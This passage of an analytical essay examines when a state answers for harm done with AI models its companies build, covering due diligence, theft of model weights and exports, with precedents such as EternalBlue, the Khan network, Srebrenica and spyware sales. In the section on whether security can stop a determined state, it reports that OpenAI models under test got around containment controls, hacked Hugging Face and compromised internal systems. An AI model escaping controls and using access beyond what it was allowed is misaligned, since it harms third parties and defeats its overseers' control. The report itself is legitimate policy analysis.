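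Kenny's argument is stronger on what states have accepted. Khotcholava (2026), in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*, counts only 37 states that have published positions on international law in cyberspace, fewer than one in five UN members. C would have a respectable argument that a binding duty exists, but it could not count on a court to agree.

The ILC may eventually narrow the dispute. It took up due diligence as a separate topic in 2025 and appointed Ridings as special rapporteur, the member who prepares reports for the others to debate. Her first report appeared in spring 2026. According to UNIDIR, she acknowledges in it that the legal character of due diligence is uncertain, and proposes to identify elements common to general international law and specialised fields, possibly including cyberspace.

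*Due Diligence at a Crossroads* (Ridings, 2026) describes how scholars increasingly see due diligence as a standard of conduct attached to other obligations. Yet Ridings also points out that states' positions on cyberspace revive the older idea that it is a duty in its own right. If she is right, a state's failure to control a dangerous activity could be a breach even where no specialised treaty covers it. But someone would still have to decide which rights of other states the duty protects, and that could take years. Oyarzábal recalls that the International Law Association, a body of lawyers, discontinued its own earlier study group because it lacked a method that worked across different fields. The International Law Commission's official guide to the topic, *Due diligence in international law* (2026), lists the final outcome as "work in progress".

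### A copied model runs abroad

Even a binding duty might not cover a copied model. The mines in Corfu Channel were in Albania's own waters, and the UN norms concern digital activity in a state's territory or passing through it. If B attacks the hospitals with a model running on servers in A, the attack comes from A's territory. But if B copies the weights and runs them at home, the attack may never pass through A's territory. C would then find it easier to complain to the state where B's computers are.

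C's best reply is to focus on what happened in A before the attack. The company trained the model there, and either the company published it from there or B copied it from a data centre there. In Trail Smelter, too, the activity was in one country and the damage in another. But the fumes drifted over the border by themselves, whereas the model harmed C's hospitals only when B used it.

The ILC's draft articles on transboundary harm make that difference hard to avoid, because they cover only activities that risk causing harm through their "physical consequences". According to the ILC's commentary, the harm must follow from the physical nature of the activity. In its example of a weapons stockpile, the articles cover the danger that the explosives will go off by accident, but not the danger that someone will use the weapons in a war. Similarly, the articles might cover a fire at A's data centre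 that sent toxic smoke into C, but they probably do not cover B's attack with a copied model, because the patients' deaths, though physical, do not result from any physical property of the data centre.

Coco and Dias (2024) try to avoid the problem by applying the duty earlier. In *Handle with Care*, a chapter written in 2021, they argue that states must take care over the design and development of AI as well as its use. They propose impact assessments, testing, continued oversight and regulation, all of which A could require while the model was still in the laboratory. This is sensible policy, but it does not fully answer the legal objection. A duty to act early must still cover the kind of harm that later occurs, and the dispute is about whether it covers misuse of a copy abroad.

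Due diligence may not depend on territory. Oyarzábal thinks a strictly territorial duty may fit poorly with cyberspace, and has asked the ILC to consider whether the duty is instead about how states should behave towards one another. He mentions a 2025 resolution by the Institut de Droit International, a learned society of international lawyers, that discussed due diligence and sovereignty without referring to territory or borders. If the ILC and enough states took that view, A could owe C a duty to control its developers wherever the copies ended up. At present, C's legal claim is strongest when servers in A run the model during the attack, and much weaker when B runs a copy abroad.

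### Power over a release

Whether a government has power over a private laboratory is partly a question of fact, and events in the United States in 2026 provide some evidence. A June executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

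Early access lets the government learn what a model can do, and the withdrawal shows that the government can stop a company from supplying a model. A government with both powers would struggle to convince C that it could not control its developers. Saying that the testing was voluntary would not help much, since officials had used compulsory powers in the same month.

The evidence is weaker for open models, which nobody can recall once people have downloaded them. The state therefore has to use its power over such a model before release.

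A must take reasonable measures, but it does not have to stop every model that might be dangerous just because it has the power to. If A tested a model thoroughly, found little risk and let the company publish it, A could have met its duty even if B later found a way to attack hospitals with the model. A's approval would not make the release A's own act, just as a regulator does not become the manufacturer of a medicine by licensing it. The release would be A's own act if A had ordered the company to publish the model.

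If only actual knowledge counts, states have an incentive not to test. Suppose A tests a model and learns that it can disable hospital equipment, while another state never examines its companies' models. A is then in a worse legal position because it tested. Oyarzábal's emphasis on what a state ought to have known would reduce this problem, because the other state could be at fault for failing to test.

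C would also have to prove what A's officials knew, but governments may keep their test results secret. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the US administration was withholding information about its framework. Britain had a similar difficulty in *Corfu Channel* because Albania controlled the waters and much of the evidence. The ICJ let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, provided it left no room for reasonable doubt. C could likewise cite the dates of A's tests and any warnings that outside researchers had published.

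### Subsidy, pressure and licence

The legal test for attribution is narrow for good reasons. If states answered for everything their companies did, they would have to supervise every company closely, and courts would have to guess how much each government grant or speech had influenced a company's decision. These reasons justify limiting a state's legal responsibility, but they do not show that a government is blameless whenever a company makes the final decision.

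Moral responsibility extends further than legal attribution most clearly when a state pressures a developer. Suppose an official in A tells a laboratory that a rival will get a large government contract unless the laboratory releases its model in March. The laboratory had planned to release it in June, after a security review. It skips the review, and B finds a weakness that the review would have caught. The official gave no order and the laboratory could have refused, so C would struggle to prove effective control. Yet the official pushed the laboratory to take a risk with other people's safety. The laboratory's free choice does not excuse the official, just as the thief's choice did not excuse the decorator who left the door unlocked.

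A subsidy is usually weaker grounds for blame. Almost every company benefits from public roads, courts and universities, and making A answer for every product those companies sell abroad would be absurd. A's responsibility should depend on how the money affects the risk. If A pays for a new data centre on condition that the company beats its rival, but requires nothing on security, the subsidy encourages the company to hurry. If the same grant pays for guards, testing and secure hardware, it may make C safer. A government funding a project can also attach safety conditions at little extra cost, so it has less excuse for omitting them.

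When A licenses a model or decides not to block its release, A is responsible for how well it used that power. A government that read a worrying test report and approved the model anyway is more responsible than one that had no authority to intervene. It is more responsible still if it publicly said the model was safe, because C's hospitals might have relied on that assurance and put off their own repairs.

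The wider moral test can also count in a government's favour. A state that spends billions on AI but insists on serious security may be less responsible than one that spends nothing and ignores repeated warnings about its companies. The company is responsible in both cases. How much compensation the state or the company should pay is a separate question, but A's government cannot settle the question of its own responsibility just by showing that a private company trained the model.

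## Theft: the duty to guard what one builds

If B breaks into a data centre in A and copies the model, A is the victim of a crime. It has lost control of an expensive model and perhaps its lead over a rival. But the patients in C may complain that A was careless with a dangerous model and that they were harmed as a result. A's ministers may resent being blamed for a theft that A itself suffered.

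Both complaints can be justified. Suppose a pharmacist leaves a cabinet of poisons unlocked, and a burglar takes a bottle and kills a family with it. The burglar has wronged the pharmacist as well as the family, just as the vandal who took the bulldozer wronged the worker who had left the keys in it. The pharmacist therefore has a claim against the burglar, but the family's relatives can still justly blame the pharmacist for leaving the cabinet unlocked.

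The pharmacist example also suggests why A might owe C care. The decorator who left a door unlocked was working for the householder, but the pharmacist had promised the family nothing, just as A has promised C nothing. The pharmacist still owed them care because he chose to keep something that could kill them and could foresee that a thief might use it. On this view, A has a moral duty to everyone a thief could foreseeably harm with the model, wherever they live.

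### How much care A owes

The care A owes depends on how much damage the model could do, how badly thieves want it and what protection costs. The American judge Learned Hand put similar considerations into a formula in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose and sank. He considered it negligent to omit a precaution that costs less than the loss it can be expected to prevent. If protection costs *c* and lowers the chance of theft from *p* to *q*, and a theft would cause a loss of *L*, then A is negligent to go without protection when *c* < (*p* − *q*) × *L*.

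Suppose, with invented figures, that better protection costs $200 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of theft from 10% to 4%. A theft would cost state A $1 billion and people abroad $5 billion. The protection then prevents an expected loss of $360 million a year (6% of $6 billion), which is more than it costs, so state A is negligent if it goes without. But only $60 million of that is state A's own loss, so a government that counts only its own losses will conclude that the protection isn't worth $200 million.

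Now suppose A learns that several foreign agencies are trying to steal the model. Their efforts triple the chance of theft, to 30% without the protection and 12% with it. The protection would now prevent an expected loss of $1.08 billion. A's share of that loss is $180 million, still less than the protection costs.

For a racing state, the cost of protection includes the cost of delay. If installing the protection in the original example would also hold up A's next model and lose its companies $300 million in sales, the total cost would be $500 million, and A would be excused under the formula. That result is hard to accept, because it counts a dollar of profit in A the same as a dollar of damage in C, and a state may not endanger foreigners merely to enrich its own people. Delay should count for more if it would leave A's citizens open to attack. The formula is therefore best used as a minimum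 standard, which a state may meet and still have been careless.

### EternalBlue

The clearest precedent is a hacking tool called EternalBlue. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications, built it to exploit a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The agency kept the flaw secret because a repair by Microsoft would have made the tool useless. A group called the Shadow Brokers then obtained the tool and published it online (Fortune, 2017). Microsoft had issued a repair a month earlier, on 14 March 2017. The Washington Post reported that the NSA had used the tool for more than five years and had alerted Microsoft after learning of the theft.

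Many computers still lacked the repair on 12 May, when attackers used the exploit to spread a program called WannaCry. According to a White House (2017) briefing, it locked hundreds of thousands of computers in more than 150 countries and demanded ransoms, but paying did not unlock them. The harm in Britain resembled that in the running example. The ICO, the British data protection regulator, reports that the attack disrupted at least 34% of the trusts that run the health service's hospitals in England. The trusts cancelled more than 19,000 appointments in a week, and in five areas patients had to travel further for emergency care.

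In June 2017, the Russian military launched a second program, NotPetya, against Ukraine. The Council on Foreign Relations (2018) links its spread to the flaw that the NSA leak had exposed. NotPetya also spread in other ways, including with stolen passwords, so EternalBlue cannot account for all the damage. The security company ESET estimated that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). The Danish shipping company Maersk alone lost about $300 million. American officials later said, in remarks collected by the American Presidency Project, that the attack had disrupted medicine production and kept several US hospitals from creating electronic records for more than a week. Neither Ukraine, which was Russia's target, nor Denmark had any part in the NSA's decision to build the tool.

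Governments blamed the attackers. In December 2017, Tom Bossert, the US president's homeland security adviser, announced that North Korea was behind WannaCry and said five other governments had joined in denouncing it. In his opening remarks, he called the attack "careless and reckless" and did not mention the tool's American origin. In February 2018, Britain and the United States blamed the Russian military for NotPetya.

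In Britain, the National Audit Office, which examines public spending, found that the health department had been warned about cyberattacks on the health service a year before WannaCry. According to the ICO, all the affected organisations had the same weaknesses and could have taken simple steps to protect themselves. These failures reduce the NSA's responsibility only if blame is a fixed amount to be shared out. The patients whose appointments were cancelled controlled neither the agency's tools nor their hospital's software.

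Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, made the main public case against the NSA in *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online*. He compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military. He accepted that Microsoft had the first responsibility for dealing with such attacks. He also said governments should have to report flaws to software makers "rather than stockpile, sell, or exploit them", but he did not ask the NSA to compensate anyone.

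Smith objects more to the NSA keeping the flaw secret than to how well it guarded the tool. If the agency had reported the flaw when it found it, there would have been no secret tool to steal. According to WGBH (2017), he also wanted governments to limit the creation of cyberweapons, while Steve Grobman, an executive at the security company McAfee, saw some need for stockpiles. Grobman's view could justify the NSA having the tool but not losing it. The agency's best defence is that it apparently warned Microsoft in time for hospitals to install the repair, though this defence is weaker because the NSA had relied for years on a flaw that left those same hospitals exposed.

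A stolen AI model is harder to neutralise than EternalBlue was. EternalBlue exploited a particular flaw, which Microsoft could repair, but a thief can use a model to keep searching for new ones, so A could not simply tell C which repair to install. But A still has the model and can use it to look for the flaws that the thief is likely to find. A should promptly share what it finds with C's hospitals, even if admitting the theft is embarrassing.

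The weights of a leading model are also a much larger file than a hacking tool, so they take longer to copy and guards have a better chance of noticing the theft, which makes failing to notice harder to excuse. But the comparison is unfair to A in one respect, because the NSA is part of the US government, whereas A's government may only supervise the company that lost the model.

### The centrifuge designs

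Stolen technology can spread to several countries, as a nuclear case shows. In the early 1970s, A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch firm that helped develop centrifuges for Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German company that enriches uranium. He gained access to secret designs, and by the end of 1975 he had taken what he knew to Pakistan and helped it build nuclear weapons. He later ran a network that sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

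A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because he had not been properly summoned. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said in 2005 that the authorities had let Khan go at the request of the CIA, which wanted to watch him. If Lubbers was right, the Netherlands' worst mistake may have come after it began to suspect Khan. An official who knows that someone is taking secrets and lets him go has much less excuse than one who failed to vet him thoroughly.

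In some ways, the Dutch failure is easier to excuse than A's. The Netherlands was developing centrifuges to make reactor fuel, not racing to build a bomb. Khan's customers also needed special metals, precisely made parts and years of work before they could use the designs, which gave other governments time to intervene. In 2003, officials seized centrifuge parts on a ship bound for Libya. A gang that copies A's weights needs only suitable computers to start using them, so A can rely much less on others to correct its mistake afterwards.

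The harm also differs, because nobody has attacked another country with a nuclear weapon that Khan's network helped to build. The network's victims have mostly had to live with danger and the cost of responding to it. The Khan case is therefore better evidence that stolen knowledge spreads than of what A would owe after an attack.

### What thieves have taken from AI developers

*Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026) describes three known thefts from the AI industry. In 2023, an intruder entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and took information about how the company develops its technology. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, of stealing large amounts of confidential material, much of it about the company's AI chips. In April 2026, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to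 leading American developers.

None of these thieves is known to have taken the weights of a leading model, which Toner calls the companies' "crown jewels". The best-known leak of weights involved LLaMA, which was not the most capable model of its day. Meta offered it to approved researchers in 2023, and within about a week someone with access had breached that trust and the model was online for anyone to download. But the absence of reported thefts is weak evidence that none has occurred. The New York Times did not report the OpenAI intrusion until July 2024, and a spy agency that had copied a leading model would have good reason to keep it secret.

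There is much more evidence of distillation. In a memorandum issued on 23 April 2026 (NSTM-4), Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" to extract abilities from American models, Asia Times reports. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI said that the Chinese government was probably aware of six companies' distillation campaigns, and that Moonshot AI had used large amounts of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

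Toner thinks distillation is probably not the main reason Chinese developers keep up, and warns that focusing on it could draw effort away from guarding against intruders and disloyal employees. But protecting the weights does not stop distillation, and distillers can adapt quickly. CNAS reports that during a distillation campaign against Anthropic, the Chinese company MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

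Distillation also shows why A's government may have a greater duty than its companies. A distiller can spread its questions across several providers, so that each sees only part of the campaign. CNAS notes that a cloud company may have promised its customers not to show their questions to the model's developer, and that legal limits make it harder for companies to share live warnings. No single company can solve this problem, but a government can change the rules on sharing.

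### Whose losses the documents count

American officials have mostly described these campaigns as a loss to the United States. The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 15 April, opens with findings that describe a threat to American security, foreign policy, intellectual property and competitiveness. The bill would order an assessment of the attacks' "economic and national security consequences", but would not require a separate estimate of harm to other countries. The September report by the three agencies likewise presents distillation as a threat to American technological leadership.

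NSTM-4 comes closer to C's concerns. In a passage quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, Kratsios warns that distillers can "deliberately strip security protocols" from the models they make. Such a model could endanger people anywhere, although Kratsios does not mention foreign victims in that passage. CNAS describes a Chinese military unit that conducts psychological warfare against Taiwan and has worked with a firm on an AI system using DeepSeek, but it lists this among the threats to US national security. Anthropic's warning involves the widest range of victims. In a report covered by Fox News, it said authoritarian governments could use distilled abilities for cyberattacks, disinformation and mass surveillance, whose victims would include those governments' own citizens.

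In the invented example, a government that reasons this way counts the $1 billion but not the $5 billion. It may still protect its models well if its own losses are large enough, and C then benefits by accident.

The same documents could help C prove the knowledge that a due diligence claim requires. After NSTM-4 and the September report, the US government could hardly say it had not expected attempts to take its companies' technology.

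The proposed remedies are aimed mainly at the takers. H.R. 8283 would create a public list of those who carry out such attacks and allow sanctions against them. For developers, it would provide guidance and a confidential channel for reporting attacks, both optional. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in April, but in mid-November Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass it. Punishing takers is also a precaution if it deters others, but it will do little to deter a state already under heavy sanctions. Bossert admitted in 2017 that there was little room left to apply pressure on North Korea.

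### Can any security stop a determined state?

A government whose model has been stolen will probably argue that a determined state can steal anything, so better security would have made no difference. RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights gives this argument some support. It describes five levels of security, the first of which could keep out amateurs and the third criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. A developer at the fifth level could withstand the most capable states even if they made the theft a top priority. RAND thought that nobody could yet reach that level, and that developers would probably need help from national security agencies to do so.

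Developers have since improved their security, but theft by states remains a serious problem. The stricter standard that Anthropic adopted in May 2025 was designed to keep weights from criminal groups, but not from a state that targeted the company. In April 2026, Toner still described American AI companies as vulnerable to intrusions and insiders. Hansen recounts how OpenAI models got around controls during testing in July and hacked the company Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, the models also compromised parts of its internal research systems. The controls in the test were meant to keep a model in, but a developer whose models can get through its defences has reason to doubt that those defences would stop a skilled outsider.

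Still, the argument excuses much less than it seems to. In the running example B may be a gang, and protection at RAND's third level might have kept it out. A cannot excuse weak security by pointing out that a state could have defeated stronger security. Jeanette Manfra of the US Department of Homeland Security, who spoke alongside Bossert in 2017, rejected the claim that defence is impossible, though she said that a company cannot defend itself alone against a state. That is a reason for A's government to help its developers. If it urges them to race but leaves them to face foreign spies alone, it is partly at fault for the result.

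Imperfect security is also worth having because delaying a theft gives C's hospitals more time to repair their software. But if the thief is a capable state, and nothing A could have installed would have slowed it down, then A was not careless in guarding the model. A may still have been at fault for building the model when it did. Suppose a laboratory director orders live smallpox before the secure rooms are ready. The night guard does everything right, but thieves cut through a temporary door. The director is at fault for not waiting, and the guard is blameless. If the rooms had been ready and the guard had fallen asleep, only the guard would have been at fault.

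A racing state can be at fault in both ways. It may train a model that it cannot yet protect, and then skip the protections it does have because they slow its researchers down. Since even an agency with the NSA's resources could lose its own tools, A's ministers can reasonably say that perfect security is out of reach. That makes their decision to build harder to excuse, because they knew it before they approved the training.

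The remaining defence is that waiting would have let a rival develop such a model first. A serious threat could justify building a model that A cannot fully protect, but not treating security as an obstacle to winning, because a rival that steals the model catches up at once. Without stopping development, A can store fewer copies of the weights, give fewer people access to them, or delay training the model in hacking until A's security improves.

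If A had an urgent reason to build the model, took every precaution it reasonably could and warned C promptly, it was not at fault for the theft. People may still have died in C's hospitals while A's were unaffected, and whether A should then compensate C depends on the case for liability without fault.

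## Export: helping a known recipient

A government that exports its model knows who B is before anything goes wrong. It can ask what B wants the model for, look into how B used earlier purchases, and refuse to sell. It can write conditions into the contract, and if B runs the model through servers in A, it can end B's access on the day of the attack. A government whose model was stolen has none of these choices. A stolen copy would do as much damage in C's hospitals, but when A sold the model to B, it is much harder for A to claim that it could not have known about B or stopped it.

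### Helping, knowing and wanting

Complicity is responsibility for knowingly helping someone else commit a wrong. Lepora and Goodin (2017), in *On complicity and compromise*, describe it as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to another's wrong. People who carry out a wrong together are more than complicit, because each bears full responsibility for it. Someone who pardons a past crime may be less than complicit, because they contributed nothing to it. If A sells B the model and B attacks the hospitals with it, A has contributed to the attack without carrying it out.

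How much a helper contributes is a separate matter from what it knows and what it wants. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of their 2013 book, combines all of these in a formula for the helper's blame:

blame = (*r* × *b* × *c*) + (*r* × *s*)

Here *b* is how bad the main wrong is, *c* is how much the helper contributed and *s* is how far the helper shared the wrongdoer's purpose. The helper's responsibility, *r*, depends on whether it acted voluntarily, knew it was contributing and knew that the result would be wrong. Suppose, on invented scales, that *b* is 10 for the attack on the hospitals and *c* is 0.6 for A's contribution. If A sold the model freely and knowingly but did not care what B did with it, *r* is 1, *s* is 0 and A's blame is 6. If A only half understood what B was planning, *r* might be 0.5 and the blame 3. If A knew and also wanted the attack to succeed, *s* might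 be 2 and the blame 8.

Nobody can measure these quantities. Oddly, wanting a petty theft to succeed also adds as much blame as wanting a massacre, because *b* is missing from the second part of the formula. But the formula still shows that A can be seriously to blame without wanting anyone in C to be hurt.

Criminal lawyers disagree about whether an accomplice must want the crime to happen. Kaiserman (2021), in *Against Accomplice Liability*, imagines a trader who sells a gun to a customer she knows wants to kill someone with it, though she has no particular wish for the victim to die. Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Complicity*, reports both positions. Judge Learned Hand held in 1938 that an accomplice must act with the purpose that the crime succeed, which would clear the trader. Others think her knowledge is enough. Bazargan-Forward doubts that such cases need a special doctrine. On his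 account, someone who supplies a robber's gun is liable simply because she culpably risked causing a robbery.

The philosopher Christopher Kutz goes further and drops the requirement of a causal contribution. Under his Complicity Principle, quoted in Pauer-Studer's *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (2018), people are accountable for what others do when they intentionally participate in it, whether or not they make a difference. Kutz gives the example of an engineer who designs control modules and has reason to believe that his company also puts them in land mines. Even if the engineer dislikes the mines, Kutz considers him complicit because he keeps working with the company. Pauer-Studer objects that Kutz relies too much on psychology, since some people can mentally separate their work from its results without discomfort. She asks instead whether a person's account of his job makes sense,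 given what the organisation does. An export official who says "I only check the paperwork" would fail that test if the paperwork exists to stop dangerous sales.

Most exports do not make A a participant in B's plans. Kutz (2000), in *Complicity*, discusses such cases as "facilitation", which means helping others do wrong without intentionally promoting it. His principle fits better if A's engineers work alongside B's officers and keep the model running during a campaign.

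### What article 16 requires

Article 16 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility sets out the general legal rule on helping another state. A state that aids or assists another state's internationally wrongful act is responsible if it does so "with knowledge of the circumstances" and the act would also be wrongful if the helper had committed it. Under this rule, A is responsible for its help, while B remains responsible for the attack.

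*Aiding and Assisting*, a Chatham House study (Moynihan 2016), lists weapons, technical support, intelligence and export credit guarantees among the forms of aid. Moral support does not count and, on the traditional view, neither does a failure to act.

The help must also have "contributed significantly" to the wrong, though it need not have been essential, according to the commission's commentary, which the United Nations has published with later decisions that cite it. Moynihan gives two examples. A state that lets bombers refuel at its base on the way to an unlawful attack contributes significantly, because the attack would be much harder without the stop. A state that gives another country's police ten jeeps for traffic duty probably does not, even if this frees older jeeps for an assault on a rebel group. Similarly, A contributes significantly if B's agents use A's model to write the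 code that locks the hospitals' records. A probably does not if B uses the model to process tax returns and moves the programmers it no longer needs to a hacking unit.

The commentary is inconsistent on this point, since a later passage mentions help that contributed "only to a minor degree". An analysis in Just Security, an American legal forum, argues that a significant contribution is sufficient but may not be necessary. Moynihan prefers the stricter reading, partly because the commission used "significantly" again in its 2011 commentary on international organisations.

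Article 16 applies only if the act would also be wrongful for A, so it does not hold A to treaties A never joined. This limit would rarely help A if B's government attacked hospitals in C, because the customary rules protecting other states' sovereignty, and hospitals in wartime, bind both A and B. It matters more if B uses the model to violate a human rights treaty that B has joined and A has not.

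### Must A intend the attack?

Article 16 mentions only knowledge, but its commentary says that the helper must have "intended" to facilitate the wrong. Some lawyers put the text first and warn that requiring intent would make the rule nearly useless, since no government announces that it is selling a model so that the buyer can attack hospitals. Others rely on the commentary and the negotiations, in which the United States asked for a narrow rule based on intent. They also fear that requiring only knowledge would discourage states from cooperating.

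Moynihan thinks article 16 does require intent, but in a sense that removes most of the disagreement. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, people intend a result if they know it will happen in the ordinary course of events. By analogy, if A is virtually certain that B will use the model unlawfully, A intends to help, even if it would prefer B not to. This seems the best reading because it covers sellers who know and do not care, and they are surely more common than sellers who hope for an attack.

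Knowing of a risk is not enough to make a state responsible under article 16. During the drafting, the Netherlands proposed covering a state that "should have known", but the commission did not take it up. This leaves a large gap for an exporter with many customers. Suppose A sells to ten governments and correctly puts the chance that each will attack hospitals at 30%. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one will attack is about 97%. Yet A is not virtually certain that any particular buyer will attack, so it may escape article 16 for every sale, even though its sales together were almost certain to help someone attack a hospital.

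A cannot avoid responsibility under Article 16 by keeping itself ignorant on purpose. Moynihan counts a state as knowing if it is wilfully blind, meaning that it deliberately avoids learning of illegality despite credible evidence. In English criminal law, the term describes someone who suspects the truth, realises that it is probable and avoids confirming it so that he can deny it later. Credible evidence includes court judgments and reports by independent monitors, but not a disputed rumour on the internet. Article 16 creates no separate duty to make enquiries, but if A has credible evidence against B and asks nothing, a court may conclude that it was wilfully blind. The ignorance of the minister who approved the sale does not excuse A if officials in A's embassy in B knew of the illegality.

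### Srebrenica and the date of the help

The Srebrenica case is the leading case on how much a helper must know. Serbia, then part of the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, had given the Bosnian Serb army money and military support for years. The International Court of Justice (2007) found little doubt that the killers had used resources from that aid. The Court described article 16 as reflecting customary law and applied a similar standard to complicity in genocide, under which an accomplice must "at the least" be aware of the killers' specific intent to destroy a group. The Bosnian Serb commanders had decided on the massacre only shortly before they carried it out, and Bosnia had not conclusively shown that anyone told Belgrade. The Court therefore held, by eleven votes to four, that Serbia was not complicit.

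The judgment takes precedence over the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007), which C's lawyers might be tempted to quote because it describes an accomplice as someone who "was aware or should have been aware" of the perpetrator's intent to destroy the group. The corresponding paragraph of the judgment does not contain the words "should have been". The Court also left open whether an accomplice must share that intent. Two of the four judges who voted against the finding on complicity addressed this point. *Declaration of Judge Keith* notes that many national legal systems require helpers only to be aware that they are helping. *Declaration of Judge Bennouna* says that requiring accomplices to share the intent would equate them with the main perpetrators.

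The judgment's rule on timing may be its most important part for AI exports. Aid counts towards complicity only if the state supplies it after becoming aware that genocide is under way or about to happen. Suppose A starts supplying B with a model in January, learns in March that B plans to attack hospitals, and B attacks in April. If B uses the model through A's servers, A is still helping in April, when it knows about the plan. If A handed over the weights in January and has done nothing for B since, its help ended before it knew. Article 16 therefore gives A a perverse reason to sell the weights, which it cannot take back, instead of access.

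The Court still held, by twelve votes to three, that Serbia had violated its duty to prevent genocide, because it knew of a serious risk, had great influence over the Bosnian Serbs and did nothing. A state can breach that duty without being certain that genocide will happen, and it cannot excuse itself by proving that its efforts would have failed. The ruling covers only genocide, but it shows that a state can fail in its duty towards victims even when nobody can prove it was an accomplice.

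C would also need a court that could hear its case. Under a principle the Court adopted in 1954, it cannot decide a claim against one state if it must first rule on the conduct of another state that has not consented. A claim under article 16 usually depends on showing that B broke the law, so B could block C's case against A by withholding its consent. C could still accuse A publicly or through diplomats. Nolte and Aust, two international lawyers who have studied complicity among allies, caution that the rules are too undeveloped to give clear answers in every case.

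### When the customer is not a state

Article 16 covers help to another state. If A's customer is a militia, a company or a gang, the article does not apply unless the customer's conduct counts as another state's. A could therefore be complicit if it knowingly sold the model to B's army, but not, under the text, if it knowingly sold the same model to rebels fighting that army.

The analysis in Just Security argues that customary law already fills part of this gap. The commission never meant its articles to be exhaustive, and armed groups now have more obligations under international law than when the commission drafted them. In Nicaragua's case against the United States, the Court did not attribute the contras' conduct to the United States, but it still found that the country had breached a duty not to encourage violations of the laws of war. In the Srebrenica case, the Court used article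 16 as a guide, although the Bosnian Serb army did not belong to a state that could be held to that article. Austria likewise argued in 2013 that countries arming the Syrian opposition could be responsible for helping it commit war crimes.

This argument is persuasive for organised armed groups, but it helps the patients little if B is a criminal gang. The gang's ransom attack may not be an internationally wrongful act, in which case A would not have assisted one and C would have to rely on due diligence. The distinction makes little moral sense, since patients are no safer when their attacker is not a state.

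### Asking about the risk before the sale

The Arms Trade Treaty, which took effect in 2014, requires exporters to consider the danger before anyone is hurt. Article 6 forbids a government to authorise a transfer if it knows at the time that someone would use the arms for genocide, crimes against humanity, attacks on civilians or certain other war crimes. If article 6 does not forbid the transfer, article 7 requires the exporter to assess whether anyone could use the arms to commit or facilitate serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law. The exporter must also consider ways to reduce the danger, and refuse to export if an "overriding risk" remains.

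Article 7 avoids two weaknesses of article 16. It applies regardless of who the recipient is, and an exporter can breach it by approving a reckless sale even if no harm follows. An exporter that put the chance of an attack at 30% would at least have to explain why it did not consider the risk overriding. But the treaty does not define "overriding", and each government makes its own assessment.

A general AI model almost certainly falls outside the Arms Trade Treaty, which covers conventional weapons from battle tanks and combat aircraft to small arms, as well as ammunition and parts. An armed drone that uses AI to find targets is covered as an aircraft. The treaty covers parts only when the exporter supplies them in a form that makes it possible to assemble the weapons, which makes it harder to argue that targeting software sold separately is covered as a component. The treaty encourages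 governments to apply its rules more widely but doesn't require them to. Its reach is also limited because the United States signed it in 2013 but never ratified it, though China joined in 2020.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states coordinated their export controls as of 2022, comes closer to covering AI because its lists include some software. *Scenario 26*, from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, explains that participants should require export licences for software "specially designed or modified" to create, control or deliver hacking tools. A general model that is good at hacking would probably not qualify, but a version that its developer had trained further for hacking might. The arrangement isn't binding, but a government can bind itself to the rules by publicly promising, in clear enough terms, to follow them.

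In war, the Geneva Conventions may require more. They oblige states to "ensure respect" for the Conventions, which the International Committee of the Red Cross reads as a duty to prevent foreseeable violations by others. As Moynihan explains, a state that knows its customer systematically commits violations with a certain weapon would have to stop supplying that weapon, even if the customer could also use it lawfully. Just Security notes that the United States and other governments appear to reject the broadest version of this reading. The Conventions are not limited to the treaty's list of weapons, so the duty could apply to a model that an army uses to choose targets.

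### What governments knew about spyware

Spyware is the closest precedent for exporting AI models. It is software, governments license its sale, and customers often depend on the seller for updates. Its victims are often the buyer's own citizens rather than people in a third country, but the exporter is in much the same position.

CCDCOE analyses an invented case in which two states license companies to sell phone-hacking tools to a third state, which uses them against journalists and opposition politicians. The licences are acts of the exporting states, but the companies' sales are not. Neither exporting state is complicit under article 16, because nothing shows that its officials knew how the buyer would use the tools. The exporting states might have breached a duty to protect human rights if they should have known about that use, although lawyers disagree about whether the duty extends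 to people abroad. CCDCOE finds no breach, because both states checked the buyer's record and revoked the licences as soon as they learned of the abuse.

Real governments have not always behaved so well. The Milan company Hacking Team sold spyware to police and intelligence agencies. In February 2014, researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab linked its software to attacks on Ethiopian journalists. Italy halted the company's exports later that year over human rights concerns but soon let them resume. In July 2015, hackers published the company's internal files, which showed dealings with the security services of Ethiopia and Sudan. Italy withdrew the company's general export licence in 2016, so it needed approval for individual sales outside the European Union.

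After the halt in 2014, Italy could not claim that it had never considered the danger. Article 16 would require more specific evidence of what officials knew about each customer. If they let sales to Ethiopia resume without asking about the journalists, they came close to wilful blindness, but if they asked and received a convincing answer, they may only have been mistaken.

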